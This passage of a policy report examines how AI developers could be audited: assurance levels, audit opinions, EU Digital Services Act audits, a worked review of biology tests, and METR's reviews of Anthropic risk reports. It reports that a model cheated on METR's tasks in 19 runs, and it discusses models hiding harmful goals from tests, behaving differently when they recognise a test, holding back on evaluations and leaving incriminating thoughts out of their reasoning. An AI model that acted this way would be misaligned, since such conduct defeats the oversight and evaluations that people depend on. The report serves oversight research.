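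Interviews can reveal that staff do not follow the written procedure, and can help the auditor work out which documents to ask for. But employees forget things, and may be loyal to the company or afraid of it, so an auditor should look for a record that supports what they say. On a site visit, the auditor can watch staff carry out a release check or inspect the security of a data centre, but this shows only that staff did the work properly that day, while they were being watched.

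### Protecting secrets without weakening the audit

Developers have good reasons to restrict what auditors take away. A thief could use stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a detailed record of how a model helped with a pathogen is itself dangerous. An auditor with several clients could also leak one developer's methods to another.

Brundage and colleagues borrow most of their remedies from other industries. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on monitored laptops. Companies planning a merger let a "clean team" read confidential files and keep its members out of decisions where they could misuse the information. An audit firm can divide the work so that few people see everything. A newer method uses secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip in which an auditor can run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, a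 developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view or keep the questions. They also suggest planting distinctive data among the questions, which would later show whether a model had been trained on them.

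Illinois lets a developer forbid copying and restrict note-taking. That protects the documents, but an auditor without a copy may be unable to prove a year later what a test log contained. The two sides could solve this by agreeing that the developer will keep an indexed copy of everything the auditor read.

Redaction is a separate problem because it concerns what other people may read after the audit. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, separates the two by requiring that confidentiality not adversely affect the audit and providing for separate versions of the report without confidential information. In Illinois, the developer writes the public summary and chooses the redactions, so a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out line hides a security detail or the missing test. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest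 that the summary is fair and that disputes about redactions go to arbitration. Illinois developers could voluntarily adopt the attestation at almost no cost.

Officials can also withhold too much. The European Commission refused a journalist's request for X's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. It presumed that disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and the Commission's own investigation, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Ombudsman found maladministration.

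### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the confidence a reader can take from an auditor's conclusion. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the audit rules for the Digital Services Act, defines reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level, based on sufficient and appropriate evidence. At this level, the auditor writes a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the company complied".

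For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. Accountants signal this by wording the conclusion in the negative: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not comply." This wording accurately reports that the auditor made a limited search for problems and found none. Illinois requires a finding on substantial compliance but doesn't name a level of assurance, so auditors should state which one they are giving.

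### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for AI companies. They mainly worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might test one model carefully and overlook a more dangerous one that the company uses only internally. Audits at higher levels of the scale leave less room for such errors, and eventually for deliberate deception.

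| Level | Access | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model; some internal documents; the company's written statements | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any intentional concealment |
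| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Months at least | Negligence; favourable results picked from many; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any decision; continuous monitoring | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply |
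| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

A January 2026 paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, though it called this uncertain. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic already seems to go well beyond AAL-1. But an audit's level also depends on what the auditors do, and access to internal systems does not show that anyone has checked the company's records against its promises.

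An AAL-1 audit would probably not support the finding that Illinois requires. Its conclusions apply to one system and cover little of the rest of the company, whereas the Illinois auditor must report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. AAL-2 fits better, and the authors estimate that it would cost about $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. For a company just above the Illinois revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

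The paper describes the scheme's levels as preliminary sketches and its cost estimates as very uncertain, and concedes that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards. It doesn't settle which companies need which level, and there is no accepted set of detailed criteria to audit against. Most of the nearly 50 authors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that could get more business from such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC.

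The levels also measure only how thoroughly the auditor investigated. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer kept to a framework that promises very little.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

The form of an opinion depends partly on materiality, the test of whether errors or departures, alone or together, are serious enough to matter. Under the European Commission rules, the auditor must set the threshold, in words or numbers, before starting work and disclose it in the report. Otherwise, an auditor could decide that a missing test was immaterial after learning which model it concerned.

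A scope limitation is anything that prevents the auditor from getting necessary evidence. For example, the client may refuse to hand over logs, or its software may have deleted them after 30 days.

Under the accountants' standards, the opinion depends on whether the auditor found a material failure or lacked evidence, and on how widespread the problem is.

| | The problem is confined to one part | The problem undermines the whole conclusion |
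|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material failure | Qualified opinion: the company complied "except for" the failure | Adverse opinion: the company did not comply |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion: the company complied "except for" whatever the missing evidence might show | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

A developer with embarrassing logs might withhold them, preferring a disclaimer to an adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. They present this as established practice, but the accounting standards they cite generally call only for a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or withdrawal from the audit. The report should at least state who caused the gap in the evidence. In Illinois, refusing access could itself breach the Act, which entitles the auditor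 to all materials reasonably necessary for the work.

### One claim, three conclusions

The developer in the earlier example claimed, "In 2028 we tested every new model for help with biological weapons before release." Suppose the company released twelve new models but lists only eleven, because it calls the twelfth an update. It has a dated test report for each of the eleven, but in one case the testers broke the company's framework by using a version that still refused dangerous requests.

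With weak access, the auditor sees the company's list and published summaries, and spends three weeks testing one model through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model). The auditor could write:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company released any of the eleven models on its list without first testing it for help with biological weapons. We did not check that the list was complete or examine the original test records. Our own tests of one model found no meaningful help for a novice.

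The auditor can't write "we confirmed" or "every new model". The tests lasted only three weeks, so "found no meaningful help" doesn't mean that the model cannot help.

With moderate access, the auditor compares the list with release announcements and computing records, finds the twelfth model, and reads all eleven test reports. The auditor checks four of the reports against the original logs, but none of the four happens to cover the faulty test.

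> In our opinion, the company's claim is incorrect because it released one new model without a test. We found a dated test report for each of the other eleven models. We checked four of these reports against the original logs and found no discrepancies. We did not establish whether the tests of the other seven followed the company's framework.

The auditor can now justify writing "in our opinion" and "released one new model without a test", provided that it has searched properly for a record. Without the last sentence, a reader might assume that the auditor had checked the quality of all eleven tests. If the question were whether the company complied with its whole framework, the auditor might give a qualified opinion that it complied "except for" the twelfth model. But a claim about "every" model is false if there is one exception, and the auditor should say so in the report.

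With deep access, the auditor reads all the logs, interviews the testers and has reliable computing records for the whole year.

> In our opinion, the company's claim is incorrect. It released one new model without testing it and tested another only in a version that still refused dangerous requests, which its framework does not permit. Computing records show no undisclosed training run above the agreed threshold.

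Here the auditor can comment on unlisted models, but only those above the threshold. None of the three conclusions contains the word "safe". Even perfect test records would not show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What happened when Europe required such opinions

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. These companies must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and take measures against them. The Commission's rules require auditors to analyse whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", a standard at least as subjective as those TechNet objected to in Illinois. The Commission published the rules in February 2024, when the first audit period for the largest social media platforms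 was half over. Solarova and colleagues note that the law sets no specific threshold for sufficient evidence.

#### Who audited and what they concluded

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that large accounting firms did most of the auditing in the first round, which ended in late 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting instead.

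The auditors give a separate conclusion on each legal duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" is milder than a qualified opinion, because it means the company complied but could improve something. If the auditors cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, they must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

This last rule makes the overall opinions almost useless for comparison. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) reports that in the first round, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that in the second, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Yet only 6% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative,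 down from 11% a year earlier, while 15% were positive with comments and 79% were positive. These percentages appear to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

The figures for the duty to reduce systemic risks are more relevant to AI, because auditors had to judge whether measures were reasonable and effective. In the second round, 30% of the conclusions were positive, 43% were positive with comments and 9% were negative. The auditors declined to conclude in the remaining 17%, or about four services. KPMG, one of the auditors, attributes the many comments to the law's broad and subjective wording and sees a need for more guidance.

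#### Declining to conclude

Auditors drew the most controversy when they declined to judge matters that regulators were investigating. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on more than a dozen of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk, because it thought the Commission's investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. Accountants would call this a scope limitation, but Meta had not caused it, and EY wrote that the company had cooperated fully.

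Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps and notes that audits matter most where regulators suspect a violation. The auditors have a point, since a firm that gives a clean opinion may soon look foolish if a regulator holds evidence the firm hasn't seen. But the firm can still report the failures it finds itself. At X, FTI audited the risk assessments despite an open investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence that they were robust and effective.

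DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) indicates that X then changed its auditor. In the second round, X received no negative conclusion on any duty but still received a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. Under the Commission's rules, however, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative. Facebook and Instagram were also under investigation but received no overall opinion. The differences between these outcomes reflect the auditors' habits more than the platforms' conduct.

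Auditors continued this practice in the third round. According to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, KPMG declined to assess several of TikTok's duties, including the protection of minors, and Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the online shop Shein. FTI again reached firmer conclusions. It rejected Pornhub's argument that age checks would push users to less safe sites, and found that the online marketplace AliExpress "has not demonstrated" that its measures against illegal products worked well enough. That wording is useful for AI audits because an auditor can support it by showing that the company's evidence is inadequate, without proving that the measures fail.

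#### What critics found in the reports

Holznagel also complains that the accounting firms mostly checked procedures. At YouTube, for example, EY inspected the company's criteria for scoring risks but apparently did not ask whether they were right. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms. A similar disclaimer in an AI safety report could remove most of the assurance that the rest of the report appears to give.

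Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round reports and found that candour seemed to count against a company. TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not get enough evidence about changes to the recommendation system, and gave a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor gave a positive conclusion, writing that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how the company distinguished minors from adults, but published no method or accuracy figure. The researchers could read only the public versions, so the missing figures may be in a confidential annex, and four reports are too few to establish a pattern. Still, the comparison shows why a report should give the evidence next to each conclusion.

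Auditors could also reach the same conclusion while reading the law differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms and found that every auditor approved the influencer advertising rules of the platform it audited, although the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently.

#### Guidance that came later

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, in which it said that asking users for their age is not sufficient. They came after the first round of audits and too late to shape most of the second. In the first round, Meta's auditor had accepted users' stated age as the test of whether Meta knew with "reasonable certainty" that they were minors. That conclusion concerned a related duty on advertising, so the guidelines did not directly overturn it, but the same test would be harder to defend now. Gjorgjiev and colleagues, of KPMG, expected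 the non-binding guidelines to shape the third round but left open how much weight they would carry. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies were comparing their child-safety measures with the guidelines by December 2026.

Europe's experience therefore shows that auditors can give opinions before benchmarks exist, but that many will avoid the difficult part if the rules let them. Europe's audits will soon include AI developers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (Dayanc, 2026, *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*), and the extra duties apply from the end of December. Under the audit rules, the first report on ChatGPT should be due around the end of 2027, just before the Illinois audit duty begins.

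### When a conclusion expires

Some conclusions don't go out of date. If the developer tested a model before releasing it in March 2028, that will still be true in 2035. But a conclusion about what a model can do, or whether its safeguards work, may be out of date within days.

The developer may retrain the model and give it new abilities, or loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless biology questions. Outsiders may discover a way around the filter. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may also be dangerous once a customer connects it to laboratory equipment. TikTok's auditor had a similar problem. The company kept changing its recommendation system, so the auditor could not establish that users' choices had worked properly throughout the audit period.

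Auditors can deal with this partly by writing the conditions into the conclusion:

> This conclusion applies to version 3.2 of the model, with the biology filter switched on, as offered in the company's own chatbot on 1 November 2028. It no longer applies if the company retrains the model, weakens the filter or connects the model to laboratory software.

The auditor must also check that the version it tested is the one customers use, and the contract should require the developer to report any change that meets the conditions. It is hard to decide how large a change must be. If every small update cancels the conclusion, no conclusion will stay valid for long, and readers will learn to ignore the warnings. Anthropic once used a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for new assessments. That trigger would be easy to apply, but it would miss a weakened filter, because weakening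 a filter requires no extra training. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review.

They suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change. An auditor might examine governance once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that change daily. When an important condition no longer holds, the auditor would mark the conclusion as under review or withdraw it. They also imagine a public website, run by an oversight body, that would show the current status of each company's audits.

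Illinois has no such body and requires only an annual audit. The Digital Services Act requires each audit to cover the period from the end of the last, so there is no gap between them. But the first reports on the big social media platforms covered the period to June 2024 and appeared only at the end of that year. An AI developer could release several models in that time. Until a regulator runs a status page, auditors could publish their own, with the version, the date and, where necessary, the word "withdrawn", if they negotiate that right before signing the contract.

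## Making a subjective safety judgement reviewable

When an auditor concludes that tests were good enough, a second person needs the auditor's reasoning as well as the test record to check that judgement. The conclusion can include a version number, a date and a list of conditions without explaining why the auditor reached it. The explanation matters much less when the auditor reports only that a test record exists, because a second person can look for the record.

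Critics who call a safety judgement subjective may mean that another auditor would have judged differently, that nobody can tell whether the judgement is right, or that it isn't reviewable because nobody can see how the auditor reached it. A judgement is reviewable if another expert with the same material can follow the reasoning, test its parts and dispute them.

A judgement can have one of these properties without the others. Two auditors who trust the same faulty test will agree and be wrong. An auditor who approves a test on a hunch may be right, but nobody can learn anything from it. If a well-documented judgement is mistaken, a reader has a fair chance of finding the mistake.

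Even the first auditors in a new field can make their judgements reviewable, because reviewability depends mostly on what they write down and keep, though the developer has to let reviewers see the evidence. Auditors have less control over agreement, which depends on how other auditors think, and over correctness, which depends on facts that may stay unknown for years. For example, a model that could help someone make a pathogen looks harmless until someone tries to use it that way.

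### One claim, seven steps

In the running example, the developer tested eleven of its twelve models. Suppose it tested one of them, Model 7, on time and in the right version, and the auditor must now decide whether that test was good enough. All figures for Model 7 are invented.

#### 1. State the claim

"Model 7's biology tests were adequate" doesn't specify what they were adequate for. The audit team rewrites it:

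> If Model 7, with its safeguards removed, could meaningfully help a novice produce one of the listed pathogens, the May 2028 tests had at least an 80% chance of revealing that.

The team then defines a novice as someone with a year of university biology, no laboratory training, $20,000 and three months. It defines help as meaningful if novices with the model complete at least 10 percentage points more of a set of laboratory tasks than novices with a search engine. The developer, in its framework, or a public authority should choose the 80% figure. If neither has, the auditor has to disclose that it chose the figure itself and explain why.

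#### 2. Set decision rules before seeing the results

The developer's testers had taken part in a blind trial. A separate group secretly trained some copies of the model on a harmless laboratory procedure that the original didn't know, and the testers had to find the altered copies. Before opening the results, the lead auditor writes down what would count and sends the page to a reviewer, who dates it:

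- The tests were adequate if the testers used a version that did not refuse requests, found at least 80% of the altered copies, and got the same result after discarding every transcript in which the model seemed to recognise the test.
- They were inadequate if the testers used a version that refused, or found fewer than 60% of the altered copies.
- Otherwise, the developer has not shown that they were adequate.

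Setting the rules in advance stops the team from changing the standard after it sees the developer's results. If a rule turns out to be foolish, the team may change it, but it records the change and gives the conclusion under both versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, describes what happens without such rules. Anthropic never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the company treated it as a sign of dangerous goals. A reader therefore can't tell which results would have counted against Anthropic's claim.

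#### 3. Build the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it, and the auditor reconstructs the argument if the developer hasn't. Splitting the main claim into smaller ones lets a critic attack a single part. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes eight numbered claims in its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Its four subclaims draw on experience with earlier models, models that researchers deliberately trained badly, the training of the current models and tests of them.

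The case for Model 7 also has four parts:

- The tasks cover the steps at which novices usually fail. The team's biologist compared them with records from student laboratories.
- The testers tried hard enough. They found five of the six altered copies.
- The model was not holding back. It seemed to recognise the test in 3% of transcripts, and discarding those did not change the result.
- The scores are right. Two people regraded 100 answers and changed four.

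The main claim needs all four parts to be true.

#### 4. List assumptions and contrary evidence

The team assumes that removing the safeguards did not make the model less capable, that testers who can find a harmless procedure could find a dangerous one, and that the developer handed over every transcript. The evidence it lists against the claim is the altered copy that the testers missed and two volunteers who completed a task the testers had thought impossible for novices. An employee also mentioned that the best prompt writer was on leave that month.

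Reviewers often find it more useful to identify a missing assumption than a faulty one. For example, METR pointed out that part of Anthropic's argument worked only if no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had stated this assumption in its 2025 report but left it out of the new one.

#### 5. Have a second team judge independently

Two people who took no part in the first team's work receive the evidence, definitions and rules, but not the team's conclusion. They may also ask the developer for more evidence, so that they aren't limited to what the first team chose.

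The tests had detected five of the six copies, or 83%, so the first team concluded that they were adequate. The second team disagreed because, with only six copies, that result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Both teams followed the rule, which did not specify how many copies the trial should include.

#### 6. Record dissent

The teams exchange written conclusions before they meet, so that the most senior person can't settle the matter by speaking first. The lead auditor then sides with the second team. The biologist disagrees because she thinks the hidden procedure was harder to find than a dangerous one would be, which makes five out of six a strong result. The report includes her view and her reason.

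The disagreement is about the size and difficulty of one trial. That is the most useful fact, and a compromise such as "broadly adequate" would have hidden it. The developer can settle much of the disagreement by running a larger trial.

#### 7. State confidence and what would change the conclusion

The lead auditor is 90% sure of each part of the case except the testers' effort, which gets 80%. If the parts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58%. Four fairly convincing parts make a rather unconvincing whole, which is easy to miss when reading them one at a time. The percentages are themselves judgements, but they tell a reviewer where the doubt lies. The auditor writes:

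> The developer has not shown that its tests of Model 7 were adequate, though we think it slightly more likely than not that they were. We would judge them adequate if the same testers found at least 28 of 30 altered copies in a new trial, and inadequate if the testers found fewer than 18. One member of our team would already accept the tests, for the reasons given below.

The upper figure was chosen because testers whose true detection rate was only 80% would find 28 or more copies less than 5% of the time.

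### What financial auditors do with judgement

Much of this procedure comes from accounting, where auditors have had to defend uncertain judgements for decades. ISAE 3000 requires the file to be clear enough for an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the work to understand what the auditors did, what they found and how they made their significant judgements. The practitioner doesn't have to agree with the judgements. If something in the file is inconsistent with the conclusion, the auditor must document how they dealt with it. For Model 7, the practitioner might be a specialist at another firm who reads the file in 2030 to find out why the lead auditor overruled the biologist.

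American rules for audits of listed companies are stricter. A team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. Once the file is closed, nobody may remove anything from it, and whoever adds a document must record the date, their name and the reason.

Accounting estimates are the closest parallel to a safety judgement. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will never be repaid, and no document contains the answer. The auditor can test the bank's method and assumptions, make a separate estimate and compare the two, or look at what borrowers did after the end of the year. Auditors also look for bias across the whole set of estimates. If every estimate increases profit, the set is probably biased, even if each estimate is defensible by itself. Someone auditing an AI developer could check release decisions in the same way. If the developer resolved twelve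 doubtful test results and all twelve favoured release, that pattern is worth reporting even if none of the decisions would be worth reporting individually.

A going-concern opinion, in which an auditor doubts that a company can stay in business, usually covers about a year. AI safety judgements would benefit from a fixed period too. "The safeguards will probably hold for six months" is easier to review than "the safeguards are effective", because a later reader can check whether the safeguards held.

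Auditors of many listed American companies must also describe their critical audit matters, the points that required especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. They explain why each one was difficult and how they dealt with it, without changing their overall opinion. In an AI safety audit, the tests of Model 7 would be a critical audit matter.

Reviewing a safety judgement differs from auditing a bank's loan estimates in some important ways. Borrowers repay their loans or default, so the bank's auditor eventually learns how good the estimate was. Most AI models will never meet a determined attacker, so a lack of incidents doesn't show that a model is safe. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which isn't a problem with loans. Finally, accountants have similar training, so "an experienced practitioner" describes a large group of people who would read a file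 in roughly the same way. A biologist and a specialist in model testing might each find half of the Model 7 file incomprehensible, so it needs more explanation or two reviewers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest thing to this procedure in practice is a series of reviews by METR, a non-profit evaluator. In these reviews, which are not compliance audits, METR examines reports in which Anthropic argues that its own models pose little risk of catastrophe. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training of future models. Anthropic published it with one internal review and one by METR.

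#### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

METR rates each of Anthropic's main claims on whether the company presents the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. Separate ratings show readers when METR agrees with a claim but finds the reasoning for it weak, which a single grade would not. Of the 15 claims it rated for Opus 4.6, METR agreed with nine, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight.

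METR was uncertain about one claim, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably tell that some of the test scenarios were artificial, and knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it warned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

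METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic didn't have it on the day of release. An auditor judging whether a developer had good grounds for a release should leave such evidence out, or at least report it separately.

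The gap was wider in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it. Based on that report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests and because no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

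#### What the records let METR find

Some of METR's best criticisms came from comparing one record with another. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a staff survey in which none of 16 participants thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found in another Anthropic document that five of them had first answered differently. Three had called it likely and two had thought it already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question or felt some pressure, but METR couldn't tell because Anthropic had not described the follow-up in detail. In the May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Anthropic revised the report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer objected to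 how it presented the evidence.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, and Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. One interview is very little evidence, but METR found no substantial inconsistency in it.

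METR has changed its mind too. An earlier draft of its 2025 review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. In 2026 it published its reviews of both the original and the revised report on Opus 4.6, with a list of what it had dropped and why. This is good practice because readers can see how much the company's replies changed METR's judgement. However, some of those replies were private. METR marks these points as resolved by private correspondence, and outsiders have to trust that the explanation was good.

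METR was not a second team in the strict sense of step 5. It received Anthropic's internal review in draft, both in 2025 and for Opus 4.6, so its reviews and Anthropic's may have influenced each other. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's Opus 4.6 review and of a later one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It vetoed neither and redacted nothing from the later review. METR rephrased one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

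#### What stayed redacted

Redaction did little harm in the first reviews. Anthropic removed five passages from its public report on Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR read all five and judged whether Anthropic's reasons were accurate, whether it had balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. METR noted that one of the four passages removed to protect intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage. None of the five had much influence on METR's conclusions.

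Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the early warning threshold that Anthropic set itself as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August report that it did not believe it had reached that point. Four METR researchers then spent 11 weeks examining internal data for their November 2026 review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

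METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was open about its doubts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes it as saying that its view of what might slow progress changed several times as more data arrived, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

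Readers lose little by taking a reviewer's word for evidence that has only one sensible reading, but when it has several, they need to see it to know whether they would have read it the same way. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Rodriguez, it also conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

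Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious reason for keeping the evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a second group of reviewers, who could be bound by the same duty of secrecy and report whether they read the evidence as METR did. The terms Anthropic announced in October for METR's embedded staff should help somewhat. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they limit redactions to areas such as customer data, privileged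 information and certain details of model architecture.

### A rubric tried on two systems

A rubric can make judgements easier to compare by describing in advance what each grade means. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which received some funding from the accounting firm PwC, presents a rubric for AI systems in general. The rubric covers every stage from the decision to build a system to its monitoring in use. At each stage, the assessor grades both how people worked and the results, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and then grades the whole system.

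The researchers tried it on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still being tested. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. The interviews revealed problems that testing the software alone would have missed. A manager attributed the tagging tool to the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, and its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people.

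This is encouraging evidence that a structured set of questions can expose bad decisions, but much weaker evidence about the grades. The researchers ran both trials themselves and used the first system to develop the rubric. They collected no data on how well either system performed, so they couldn't properly test the half of the rubric that concerns results. They acknowledged these limits and called the work exploratory.

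They also did not report whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade. Two researchers compared how they had sorted the themes in three interview transcripts and found substantial agreement, but sorting themes is a different task from grading a system. The wording of the rubric suggests that grades would vary. In one sample row, the descriptions of "intermediate" and "industry-leading" practice begin with the same sentence, but the intermediate team has "some room for improvement", which is true of almost every team. When the researchers showed the rubric to six experts, two did not expect many errors, but three thought that errors could arise from assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements, among other causes. One of the six also found the rubric less applicable to general-purpose AI, which is what an Illinois auditor would be assessing.

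Neither METR's reviews nor this trial had two teams rate the same safety claims without seeing each other's answers, so they can't show how often competent auditors would disagree. That rate is the most important evidence for assessing the industry's complaint about subjectivity.

### Measuring agreement

The measurement would be cheap. Suppose that two teams each receive the same 50 safety claims with the supporting evidence and rate every claim as adequately supported or not. These results are invented:

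| | Team B: adequate | Team B: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: adequate | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Team A: inadequate | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The teams agree on 38 of the 50 claims, or 76%, but they would often agree by chance because both approve most claims. Team A approves 74% and Team B approves 70%. If they rated at random at those rates, they would both approve 0.74 × 0.70 = 51.8% of claims and both reject 0.26 × 0.30 = 7.8%, so they would agree on 59.6%.

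Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.760 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.41 is on the border between "fair" and "moderate" on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, though the labels are arbitrary. With only 50 claims, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, so a regulator shouldn't rank audit firms on a difference of 0.1.

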